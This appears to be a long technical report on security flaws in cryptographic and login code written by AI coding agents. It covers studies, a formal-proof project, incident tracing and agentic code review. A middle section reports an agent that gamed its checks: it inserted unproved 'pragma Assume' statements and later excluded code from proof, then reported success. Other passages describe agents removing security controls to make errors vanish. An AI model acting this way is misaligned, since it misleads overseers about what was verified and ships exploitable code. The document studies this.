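tag1 ⊕ tag2 = (C1 ⊕ C2)·H²
```

C1 and C2 are the ciphertexts, and L encodes their length. The multiplication takes place in a finite field, where division works and every element has exactly one square root. The attacker can see both tags and both ciphertexts, so he can divide and take the square root to find H. He can then work out S and compute a valid tag for an altered message. Longer messages give an equation of higher degree, which may have several solutions, but he can try each one.

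CTR mode encrypts the same way but has no tag, so an attacker can alter a message even if the nonce never repeats. An attacker who guesses that the first ciphertext decrypts to "SEND" can XOR that ciphertext with 1B 0A 02 00 to get D2 50 8F 34, which the program decrypts to "HOLD" without any error.

### Test vectors and a second implementation

A published test vector is a set of inputs together with the exact output that a standard requires for them. Standards bodies such as NIST publish vectors for their algorithms. A developer can also test against a second implementation by encrypting with one program and decrypting with another that different people wrote. Both methods catch errors that a round trip misses, but neither catches all four:

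| Error | Published vectors | Second implementation | A test aimed at the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | Missed, because each vector supplies its own key | Caught if the other program derives the key from the password | Decrypt with a wrong password, which must fail |
| Repeated nonce | Missed, because each vector supplies its own nonce | Missed | Encrypt the same text twice and require different results |
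| No authentication tag | Caught if the vectors are for the intended mode | Caught if the other program expects a tag | Change one byte of the ciphertext, which must cause an error |
| Derivation inputs swapped | Caught if the vectors run through the application's own code | Caught | Compare the derived key with a known correct one |

Test vectors and comparisons with a second implementation miss a repeated nonce because they check one message at a time, and each message is correct by itself. A test that encrypts twice catches a constant nonce, but not a counter that starts over when the program restarts or when the count overflows its variable. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes a real case of nonce reuse caused by such an overflow in cryptographic libraries whose developers had used formal proof.

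A report that all test vectors passed may also leave out vectors that were never run. *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026) describes running 240 NIST test cases for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a shared key that is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The noble and liboqs libraries could run all 240. The Go implementation could run only 70, because its public interface doesn't expose the functions that the other 170 need. A result of "no failures" is therefore weaker evidence of correctness for the Go code than for the other two, though the skipped cases don't indicate a flaw in it.

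### How often models misuse cryptography

An older study from Sonar, which makes the code analyser SonarQube, produced figures that are easy to misread. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, gave 4,442 Java tasks to each of five models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken, and scanned the results with SonarQube. The percentages below are shares of the vulnerabilities that the tool found in each model's code. The counts in brackets follow from them:

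| Model | Vulnerabilities | Cryptography misconfiguration | Hardcoded credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 141 | 24.8% (35) | 14.2% (20) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 116 | 23.3% (27) | 10.3% (12) |
| GPT-4o | 112 | 19.6% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 123 | 22.8% (28) | 23.6% (29) |
| OpenCoder-8B | 67 | 22.4% (15) | 29.9% (20) |

OpenCoder-8B has the highest share of hardcoded credentials, but the same number as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The largest cryptography count, 35, is fewer than one finding per hundred tasks. This rate doesn't measure how often encryption code fails, because the tasks were general programming problems and many presumably didn't need encryption.

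Veracode, which sells code scanners, reports an average pass rate of 87% for cryptographic algorithms in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), far above the 15% for cross-site scripting. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), which had the cryptography figure at 86%, explains that each model completes 80 functions, 20 for each of four weaknesses, and that Veracode's own scanner checks the code. The cryptography tasks test for CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky algorithm. Code that uses AES-GCM but repeats the nonce may well pass, because nonce errors have a different CWE number. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the tests used models without an agent or any security instructions.

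GPT-5.5 did much worse when researchers checked more than its choice of algorithm. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked it for short Java programs that performed 12 security functions, such as encrypting text or storing a key. They worded the request for each function three ways and collected 30 programs per wording. Of the 1,019 programs that compiled and used the required library, 373 (36.6%) contained at least one of 13 known mistakes, such as a constant salt or too few iterations in key derivation. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, was 58.5%. GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes with digital signatures or random numbers. Most of its mistakes were in key derivation, key storage and secure network connections, where a program has to get several decisions right at once.

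Together with Veracode's 87%, this suggests that models usually know which algorithm to choose and more often make mistakes in the settings and secrets used with it. Bai and colleagues' weak-cryptography cases, most of which left an insecure call in place, are an exception. But the 36.6% probably overstates the problem for real applications. Lu and colleagues asked for a complete program in a single class with a main function. Such a program has to get its password from somewhere, and hardcoding it counts as a mistake. They also switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning and gave it one attempt, with no chance to compile or revise.

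*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) evaluates 240 encryption programs from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder, of which only 56 compiled. It reports vulnerabilities in 57% of those 56, but that figure includes programs that crash when decryption fails, which is a much smaller problem than a leaked key. Only two programs had a critical flaw. One had a key written into the code. The other generated a good random nonce but used it for two encryptions. It encrypted the same text both times, so combining the ciphertexts would reveal nothing new, but a developer who copied the pattern for two different texts would expose them both. The general-purpose analyser CodeQL found neither flaw, and its only two warnings were false alarms.

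The models may also contain information about secure code that they don't use when writing it, like the agents that could identify their own mistakes when Sun and colleagues asked. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) describes 48,000 pairs of programs, one secure and one insecure, that differ in a single cryptographic decision. The researchers compared how five models represent the two versions internally and found that the differences depended more on the type of mistake than on the programming language. Adding one fixed adjustment to each model's internal activity while it wrote code raised the share of secure results by 5 to 15 percentage points. This requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a commercial agent can't do it.

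None of these experiments tested agents, but *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did. It asked agents running nine recent models to find and repair vulnerabilities planted in 353 software projects, and the best combination of agent and model succeeded 28.33% of the time. The tasks cover 151 types of weakness, so this result doesn't measure performance on cryptography specifically. How often current agents misuse encryption when they can run and revise their own code is still an open question.

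### Agents that had to satisfy a prover

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software and proofs about it in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Philipp first used Codex with GPT-5.5, then switched to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. A human supervisor chose the direction and reviewed results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

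The agent started from a standard or a description, wrote tests, a specification and the code, and then ran a tool called GNATprove. The specification consists of contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees. GNATprove turns every contract, and every place where the program could fail while running, into a proof obligation. For example, if a line writes to position `Index` of a buffer, the obligation is that `Index` lies inside the buffer for every possible input. Automatic solvers try to prove each obligation. If they can't, the agent gets an error message and tries again. The solvers couldn't prove two difficult pieces of mathematics, one in ML-KEM and one in AES, so the agent proved them in Isabelle, a tool in which the user supplies the steps of the proof.

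GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, but they establish different things for different parts of the software:

| Software | What the proof establishes | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES, X25519 key exchange | The result matches a mathematical model | 34,820, together with the next row |
| Ed25519 signatures and five post-quantum schemes | No run-time errors | |
| IKEv2, which sets up VPN connections | No run-time errors | 2,039 |
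| TLS 1.3 and a chat client | No run-time errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Parsers match the data format; otherwise no run-time errors | 2,696 |
| SSH | No run-time errors | 1,190 |
| Hash map, a general data structure | The result matches a mathematical model | 5,039 |

A person wrote the hash map, so agents wrote the code behind only 44,241 of the obligations. The more important limit is in the middle column. Freedom from run-time errors means the program never reads outside a buffer, overflows a number or uses a value it hasn't set. This is valuable because attackers commonly use memory errors to take over programs. But an encryption function that returned its input unchanged could have the same guarantee. No network protocol in the collection has a proof that it follows its standard or keeps an attacker out.

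Philipp also ran 1,600 tests. Most of the cryptographic functions had to reproduce published test vectors, and the protocols had to work with established programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH. The agents generated some of the tests, and nobody audited those separately. If an agent misread a standard, the same mistake could appear in both its code and its test.

ML-KEM, the SSH prototype and FrodoKEM (another post-quantum scheme) together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the six weeks a junior developer needed for a similar result. He puts the saving at 20 to 40 times, but this estimate rests on a single comparison.

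### Defects that survived the proofs

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the larger ones pack more bits of the message into each number. The agent's encoder always packed two, which is correct for the smallest size, so it passed the published test vectors for that size. GNATprove found nothing wrong, because packing the wrong number of bits doesn't cause a run-time error. The mistake was found only when the encoder failed the vectors for the larger sizes. A developer who tested only the smallest size would have had no warning, even with a complete set of proofs.

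The SSH code contained a real example of inputs in the wrong order. Each side of an SSH connection derives its encryption keys by hashing four values that it has joined together:

```
standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

K is the secret the two sides have just agreed on, H is a hash of their earlier messages, and X is a letter that makes each key different. Again every proof obligation held, because no contract specified the order. The opening handshake with OpenSSH also worked, because the signature it checks depends only on H, but the first encrypted packet failed to decrypt. If the agent's client had connected to a server running the same code, both sides would have derived the same wrong keys and everything would have worked, just as in a round-trip test. The wrong keys were probably as hard to guess as the right ones, so the error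 broke compatibility but probably didn't expose any data.

### An agent that silenced the prover

During the first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some of the obligations. It added statements like this one and reported success:

```ada
pragma Assume (Index in Buffer'Range);   -- GNATprove accepts this without proof
Buffer (Index) := Value;                 -- so this line now counts as proved
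```

`pragma Assume` is for facts that a developer knows from elsewhere and the tool can't work out. Here nobody had established the fact, so the "proved" line could still write outside the buffer. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a ban to the agent's instruction file. The agent stopped using `pragma Assume` this way, but then began marking code in many places as `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes it from proof altogether.

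The ban therefore fixed one symptom. Philipp decided against a blanket ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` because network code needs it. He relies on the instruction file and human review instead. A script could at least list every new exclusion and assumption for the reviewer. Without such a list, the agent's report of success is hard to interpret, because the number of unproved obligations reaches zero whether the agent proves them or removes them.

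### Timing

Encryption code can leak a secret through its running time, just as the rewritten Django login check did. Suppose a program compares an authentication tag with the expected one like this:

```python
for a, b in zip(tag, expected):
    if a != b:
        return False          # stops at the first wrong byte
return True
```

A tag with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject than one with a wrong first byte. An attacker can try all 256 values for that byte, keep the slowest and move on to the next byte. A 16-byte tag takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different attempts instead of up to 2¹²⁸, although the attacker has to repeat each one many times to measure such small differences. The round-trip test, the vectors, the second implementation and a proof of functional correctness all miss this because they check only the output.

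Philipp gave the agent a separate check that its code had to pass before the code counted as finished. The check uses two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to look for running times that depend on secrets. He lists it for AES, X25519, Ed25519, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM. It is still a test, so it would miss any leak that the tools don't trigger.

### What depends on the specification

When GNATprove proves a contract, the code satisfies it for every input, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. This guarantee assumes that the tools work correctly, including a compiler that nobody has verified. It also covers only the code that was proved, which excludes Philipp's random number source, even though unpredictable keys and nonces depend on that source.

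The contract itself can be wrong, even when specialists write it. Kobeissi found 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves, among them a wrong constant in ML-KEM. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs in nine years of use of HACL*, another verified library. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish their specifications in a form that a prover can read. With such a specification, the prover would have rejected the transposed SSH keys, and the agent would not have had to translate the standard itself.

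Even a perfect specification of an algorithm doesn't cover whether an application uses it sensibly. The AES code in Philipp's collection includes ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext, revealing repetition. The proof establishes that the code computes ECB correctly, but doesn't address whether ECB is suitable for encrypting notes. Similarly, a correct AES-GCM function takes its key and nonce from the calling program, which can use a fixed key or repeat a nonce without violating the function's contract.

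A developer could also write a contract for the calling code, for example one requiring each encryption to use a higher counter value than the last. GNATprove could then check this for every sequence of calls within one run of the program. But if the counter goes back to zero after a restart while the key stays the same, the nonces repeat unless the contract also requires the program to save the counter.

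## What incidents and repository surveys show

In the experiments and proofs so far, researchers knew that an agent had written the code. When a flaw turns up in software already in use, someone has to work out who or what wrote the faulty line. This can be harder than finding the flaw, and the first answer is sometimes wrong.

### A workflow change at Snowflake

In June 2026, Red Agent, an automated attack program belonging to the security company Wiz, obtained a login token for the internal issue tracker of Snowflake, a cloud data company. Wiz (2026) describes how it did so.

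Snowflake had a public repository with a GitHub Actions workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in the repository. This one ran whenever anyone opened an issue, which is a public bug report, and created a matching ticket in the internal tracker, Jira. It needed a Jira token to do this. On 18 June, Snowflake merged a pull request that changed how the workflow handled the issue's title:

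```
before:  env:
           ISSUE_TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
         run: jq -n --arg title "$ISSUE_TITLE" ...

after:   run: TITLE=$(echo '${{ github.event.issue.title }}' | sed ...)
```

The old version put the title in an environment variable, which the shell treats as data. In the new version, GitHub pastes the title into the text of the script before the shell starts. If somebody opens an issue called `'; date; echo '`, the shell receives this line and runs the `date` command:

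```
TITLE=$(echo ''; date; echo '' | sed ...)
```

The `sed` command escapes quotation marks, but the quotation mark in the title ends the string before `sed` runs. The workflow also had a condition that appeared to restrict who could start it. The condition compared a pull request's author with a bot's name, but an issue has no pull request, so the condition was true for everybody.

GitHub's security scanner examined the final version of the pull request, including this file, and didn't report the injection. Red Agent found it on 23 June. Its first attempt failed with a syntax error, but it corrected the command and received the token, which gave read access to Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. Snowflake restored the old code the day Wiz reported the flaw and replaced the token the next day. According to Wiz, the audit logs showed that nobody else had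 used the flaw.

Wiz now considers it unclear whether AI helped to write the vulnerable line. Early coverage in SC Media (2026) said that Copilot Autofix, GitHub's tool for repairing flagged code, had co-authored the commit that introduced the vulnerability. On 17 August Wiz corrected its own account to say that Autofix's documented contribution was a repair to a different file in the same pull request. Copilot also checked the merged change and did not flag the problem. The case shows that an AI check and a scanner both missed an injection, but it is not evidence that an agent wrote the flaw. Wiz, which sells security products, still draws the lesson that AI coding tools can bring back insecure patterns. That may be true, but the incident no longer supports it.

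The faulty code leaked a login credential, although it was part of a workflow rather than a login system. It is relevant here because the change replaced a safe pattern, whose purpose wasn't obvious, with a line that seemed to do the same job and included some escaping. An ordinary test that opened an issue called "Crash on startup" and looked for the Jira ticket would pass before and after the change. In the invented vault, changing `false` to `true` similarly removed a protection. An automatic rule against pasting issue titles into scripts would have stopped the Snowflake change regardless of who or what wrote it.

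### Tracing published vulnerabilities to agents

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) tries to establish authorship for vulnerabilities on a large scale. Its Vibe Security Radar starts from public security advisories, many of which have a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. AppSec Labs' *AI Wrote the Code. The CVE Is Still Yours* explains that the researchers use `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. They then check whether AI wrote that commit. In outline:

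```
advisory  →  commit that fixed the flaw  →  lines that the fix changed
          →  commit that wrote those lines  →  signs of an AI tool
```

One such sign is the line "Co-authored-by: Claude", which Claude Code can add to a commit message.

The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026) put the count at 74 cases from 43,849 advisories as of 20 March 2026. Four days later, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 cases, 43 of them rated critical or high, from 46,831 advisories. According to the dashboard, its results may contain errors, and GPT-5.4 verified each of the ten most recent cases.

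One of these ten, CVE-2026-33890, is a login flaw in MyTube, a TypeScript application, in code that the Radar attributes to Claude Code. Someone who hadn't logged in could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. A passkey replaces the password with a private key on the user's device and a matching public key on the server. Whoever registers a passkey for an account can log in to it from then on, so the server must check who is making the request before it accepts a new one. Without that check, an attacker can log in with a valid signature even if the cryptography is implemented correctly. A functional test that registers a passkey and logs in with it would pass despite the flaw.

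Two other cases are authorization flaws in OpenClaw, a program through which people give tasks to an AI agent from chat applications. In simplified form, code like this would cause them:

```js
// CVE-2026-32021: a display name can match an allowed ID
if (allowed.includes(sender.id) || allowed.includes(sender.displayName)) accept();

// CVE-2026-31998: an empty list lets everyone in
if (allowed.length > 0 && !allowed.includes(sender.id)) return deny();
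```

In the first case, an attacker changes his display name to the ID of someone on the list. In the second, an administrator who turns on the list but leaves it empty would expect it to block everyone, but the program accepts everyone.

### Why 78 cases do not give a rate

Hanqing Zhao, who works on the Radar, told The Register that the count of 78 is a lower bound and not a ratio. Dividing it by 46,831 gives 0.17%, which doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. In the remaining cases, the researchers couldn't detect AI involvement. The tracing has to start from a fix, and only 24% of the advisories on the dashboard come with one, which rules out about 35,600 advisories before anyone looks for an AI signature.

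Many more cases go uncounted because AI signatures are missing. OpenClaw has over 300 advisories, and Zhao thinks AI wrote much of the project, but he can confirm AI's role in only around 20 because most of the traces are gone. If AI-written code were behind all 300, the Radar's total would rise from 78 to roughly 360.

Labelling also varies by tool. Eight of the ten most recent entries name Claude Code, and the other two name Devin, another coding agent. This doesn't mean that Claude Code writes the least secure code, because it may have more users and it often signs its commits. A developer who accepts an editor's suggestion and commits it under her own name may leave no trace of the tool. Five of the ten entries come from OpenClaw, so a single project's habits can change the ranking.

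The method also works poorly for missing code. A forgotten login check leaves no faulty line for `git blame` to trace, and its fix may only add new lines. Omission was the largest category among the silent failures that Bai and colleagues found, so a survey that undercounts it could miss a good part of the problem.

To learn how often agents damage login code, researchers would need this fraction:

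```
rate = AI-written changes to login code that leave a flaw
       --------------------------------------------------
             all AI-written changes to login code
```

The Radar finds only some of the cases and doesn't try to count the total number of code changes they came from, so its monthly figures also need careful interpretation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives 6 new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The rise could come from worse code, more AI-written code, more people searching for vulnerabilities or more commits with AI tool signatures.

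### Recognising AI code without a signature

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid relying on signatures by building a detector that classifies authorship from the code itself. They applied it to changes in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories from 2022 to mid-2025 and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

Their survey reports an "AI file rate" of 43.1% for CWE-916, the second highest of any type of weakness. It calls CWE-916 "Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm", which is the name of CWE-327. In the official catalogue, CWE-916 means storing passwords with a hash that is too quick to compute. The samples' weakness categories came from public vulnerability records, so the survey probably has the right CWE number but the wrong name.

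In the repository survey, the AI file rate for a type of weakness is the percentage of vulnerable samples that the detector labels as AI-written. The 43.1% for password hashing is therefore AI's share of the vulnerable samples, not how often AI gets password hashing wrong. If AI had also written that share of all password-hashing code, it would be as likely as people to make the mistake. The figure is above average, since human code accounts for over 75% of the vulnerabilities in the survey as a whole. But nobody counted the secure password hashes that people and AI wrote, so the figure doesn't show which of them makes the mistake more often.

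The detector is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of human and AI files, and its accuracy was 71.8%. Their precision and recall figures imply that it labelled about 72% of the AI files and 29% of the human files as AI. Popular repositories with no AI code could therefore show an AI file rate of about 29%, which is higher than the rates reported for Java (25.4%) and C (27.3%).

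Assuming the same error rates, a correction for CWE-916 would be:

```
(43.1% − 28.6%) / (72.2% − 28.6%)  ≈  33%
```

Even this corrected figure is doubtful, because the detector labelled only 9.65% of configuration and data files as AI-written, so its error rate evidently varies by file type. The human files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, while the AI files came from recent models working on set tasks, so some of the apparent difference between human and AI code may have been a difference between old and new code. The survey also puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, when few developers had access to such tools, which suggests many false positives.

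### Secrets in signed commits

According to SC Media, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reported earlier in 2026 that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the baseline rate. This is closer to a real rate than the Radar's count, because both the Claude Code group and the baseline include commits without a leak.

A doubled rate doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. An agent's commits may be bigger, and a commit with twice as many lines would contain twice as many secrets at the same rate per line. People who use an agent may also start more new projects, connect to more outside services or have less experience, any of which could lead to more leaks without a mistake by the agent. In some cases the user may have pasted the key into the file before the agent committed it. The baseline, however, presumably includes AI-written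 commits without a signature, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. A better comparison would follow the same developers on similar work, with and without the agent.

The cause matters less when deciding whether to scan commits for secrets, because a group with twice as many leaks is worth checking whatever the reason.

### Pull requests about security

Researchers can calculate failure rates from pull requests because they can count the harmless ones as well as the faulty ones. Two studies from 2026 used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Both began with the same 33,596 pull requests from popular repositories. The dataset was last updated on 1 August 2025, so the studies don't cover models from the past year.

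Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched pull requests from coding agents for security terms, checked the matches by hand and kept 1,293, about 4% of the total. Most of the work was supportive, such as writing tests and documentation, adjusting configuration and improving error handling, and agents repaired vulnerabilities less often. Maintainers merged these requests less often than others and took longer to review them. Rejection was more closely related to a request's complexity and wordiness than to whether it explicitly dealt with security. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the slower reviews as caution, which is plausible, though security changes may also be harder to review.

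Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, also started with a keyword search but had Gemini 2.0 Flash check the matches, which left 675 pull requests. When the data were collected, maintainers had merged 354 of them (52.4%), closed 219 without merging (32.4%) and left 102 open. Excluding the open ones, the merge rate is about 62%. Rejections often came from inactivity or missing tests rather than from a flaw a reviewer had noticed.

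To find new weaknesses, Rabbi and colleagues ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on each project before and after the agent's change. In 104 requests (15.4%), the tool reported at least one problem that hadn't been there before, 853 in total. Some of the findings relate to secrets and logins:

| Type of weakness | Findings |
|---|---|
| Inefficient regular expressions, which can let an attacker slow a program down | 306 |
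| Operating-system command injection | 110 |
| Path traversal | 87 |
| Hardcoded credentials | 48 |
| Sending sensitive data unencrypted | 14 |
| Cryptographic flaws and improper authorization | 10 or fewer per category |

Maintainers merged many of the flawed requests but rejected the one with the most findings (109). Nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the findings. The tool could also have missed flaws in the other 571 requests, just as scanners missed flaws in Ong and Vikati's experiment.

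The small numbers for authorization and cryptography may reflect the search method more than the agents' behavior. The keyword list has terms such as "vulnerability", "injection", "crash" and "race", but not "password", "login", "session", "token" or "encryption". A pull request called "Keep the vault open after a reload" matches none of the listed terms. A study of changes explicitly described as security work will miss most silent failures that start as an ordinary feature or bug fix, which are the failures reviewers are least likely to expect.

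### Two hundred deployed applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng searched whole applications for flaws, including parts that nobody had described as security work. In "vibe coding", a user describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes nearly all of it.

The researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds applications from a conversation, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed very small, very large and poorly documented ones, then kept those whose first commit came from AI and in which AI had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. Of the 9,041 that remained, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers picked 200 of the live applications at random.

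Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every application twice with different sets of security instructions. The results then went through several checks:

```
reports from 800 audits                                    11,150
after merging duplicates and confirming AI authorship       2,125
after an agent traced each flaw and tried a harmless attack 1,287
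after two researchers reviewed each one                     1,186
```

Both researchers had to agree that a flaw was exploitable, which is much stronger confirmation than a scanner's output. To check for missed flaws, two outside experts examined 20 of the applications without seeing the earlier results and found nothing new.

At least one vulnerability turned up in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). Authentication failures made up 176 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (14.8%) and affected just over half of the applications. Cryptographic failures made up 112 (9.4%). Together, these two categories account for 24% of all the vulnerabilities but 45% of those rated critical (99 of 219). Exposed secrets have no separate total because they are spread over several categories.

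The 91% figure covers applications that an agent built quickly, typically in about eight days, and that somebody put online. It doesn't cover careful use of agents in an established company, and there is no comparison with similar applications written by people. Deng and colleagues list OWASP's much lower rates beside their own but warn against comparing them directly, because the methods and applications are very different. *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, does compare them directly and concludes that broken access control is 20 times as common as in OWASP's baseline.

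That blog post is useful for another reason, since it preserves figures that the researchers have since revised:

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Applications collected | 10,517 | 9,041 |
| Minimum share written by AI | 85% | 90% |
| Vulnerabilities in 200 applications | 1,471 | 1,186 |
| Applications with at least one | 90% | 91% |
| Cryptographic failures | 304 (20.7%) | 112 (9.4%) |
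| Authentication failures | 133 (9.0%) | 176 (14.8%) |
| Controlled runs | 360 | 1,680 |

The overall prevalence barely changed, but the share of cryptographic failures fell by more than half and the share of authentication failures rose by more than half. The current paper doesn't explain why. Both figures for the share of flaws that involve encryption are therefore best treated as rough.

### How the flaws got in

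Two of the researchers read the faulty code, its history and its comments to work out how each vulnerability arose. They ended up with eight explanations:

| Explanation | Vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A security rule that nobody stated | 658 (55.5%) | A page displays outside text without making it safe |
| Design for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) | Login tokens in `localStorage`, "encrypted" with Base64 |
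| A change applied in only some places | 110 (9.3%) | A new key check that 11 older functions lack |
| A bug fix that weakened a protection | 100 (8.4%) | A login with fixed credentials, added to get around an error |
| A security step left to the user | 72 (6.1%) | A database backup committed to a public repository |
| Unfinished work | 50 (4.2%) | A login that never checks the password |
| An invented function or fact | 13 (1.1%) | A call to an encryption function that doesn't exist |
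| An insecure instruction | 9 (0.8%) | A `CLAUDE.md` file that asks for a Caesar cipher to hide an API key |

Several of these would pass a simple functional test. The unfinished login looks roughly like this:

```js
app.post("/api/auth/signin", async (req, res) => {
  const user = await storage.getUserByEmail(req.body.email);
  // TODO: Add password verification here
  req.login({ userId: user.id }, ...);
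});
```

The login works for a user who types the right password, but it also admits anyone else who knows her email address. In the Base64 example, the `encrypt` function only changes the format of the text. Encoding and then decoding returns the original, but anyone can do the decoding. In the application with the invented encryption function, the call failed, but the error handling let the program continue without effective encryption.

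The 100 bug fixes that weakened a protection are the closest real evidence for the invented session fix. In these cases, the agent resolved a visible error by bypassing or relaxing a security control, and 77% of the resulting vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. This confirms that agents make such changes in applications that people then put online. The cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers didn't count the bug fixes that left every protection in place.

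### Replaying the mistakes

The history of a flaw can only suggest its cause. To test possible causes, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each application to its state before the mistake and asked an agent for the same feature again. They varied the model, the prompt or the agent's instructions one at a time and ran each of the eight set-ups three times per vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs. The standard set-up used GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request of the kind a non-expert might write.

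The same or a similar vulnerability came back in 54 of 210 standard runs, or 25.7%. The table compares this with the main alternatives and with the 360 runs in the earlier version, which had different models:

| Set-up | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 25.7% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 13% | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 22% | 11.9% |
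| Request adds "review your changes" | 18% | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 33% | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical request | 56% | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code helped in both versions of the experiment. Asking the agent to review its changes seemed to help a lot at first but made almost no difference in the larger version. If the 360 runs were divided equally, each early percentage came from only 45 runs, so chance may explain some of the change. The different models may also explain some of it. Detailed technical requests made the results worse both times. The researchers concluded from the agents' transcripts that the agents followed these requests more literally and used less of their own judgement.

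These percentages apply only to mistakes that an agent had already made once, so 25.7% isn't the chance that an ordinary request leads to a vulnerability. The researchers checked only whether the original flaw came back, so a run could count as a success even if it introduced a different one. In 123 of the 560 combinations of vulnerability and set-up, the three identical attempts produced a mix of secure and insecure results, so a single successful attempt is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with the task.

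In the standard set-up, bug fixes that weaken a protection recurred most often, in 13 of 27 runs. Asking for production-ready code or adding security instructions reduced this to 7 of 27. The rates are uncertain because they come from only nine vulnerabilities, but they suggest that the pressure to make an error go away still affects a newer model.

The replay also casts doubt on how the researchers interpret their largest group. They class unstated security rules as a "knowledge defect", which suggests that the agent didn't know the rule. But adding the words "ready for production" to the request, which don't state any security rule, cut the rate for this group from 24.2% to 6.1%. In many of these cases, the model must have been able to apply the rule but didn't until the request mentioned production.

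The vulnerability came back in 434 runs across all set-ups. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the danger, often in a warning, comment or recommendation, and still delivered the insecure code. A user who reads the agent's messages closely could catch those cases, but the researchers found no acknowledgement in the other 344.

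## Whether review and security instructions catch these failures

Agents rarely warn about the insecure code they write, so catching it takes a reviewer, a scanner or better instructions for the agent.

### A second agent as reviewer

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer agents that look for vulnerabilities in code changes before a team merges them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 historical changes from nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox, curl and OpenSSL. Nearly all had introduced a vulnerability, and seven were attempted repairs that left one in place.

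Public security records usually name the commit that fixed a flaw, not the one that caused it. Some earlier benchmarks undid the fix and presented the result as the vulnerable change, which leads the reviewer straight to the repaired lines. Yang and colleagues instead had an agent trace the code back to the original commit. They then checked its answer, in most cases by running the same attack on three versions:

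```
before the change:               the attack must fail
with the change:                 the attack must succeed
with the change and later fix:   the attack must fail
```

Mechanical checks settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48, which included flaws that depend on timing.

Each reviewing agent received the change, its commit message and the project's code, but no Git history or web access. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reviews and gave credit only if the agent explained the cause of the flaw. Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, but a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, disagreed on only seven of its 265 results.

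| Reviewer | Flaws found | Findings per repaired change | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.0 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 2.7 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.4 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.2 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.1 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.2 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.2 | $0.02 |
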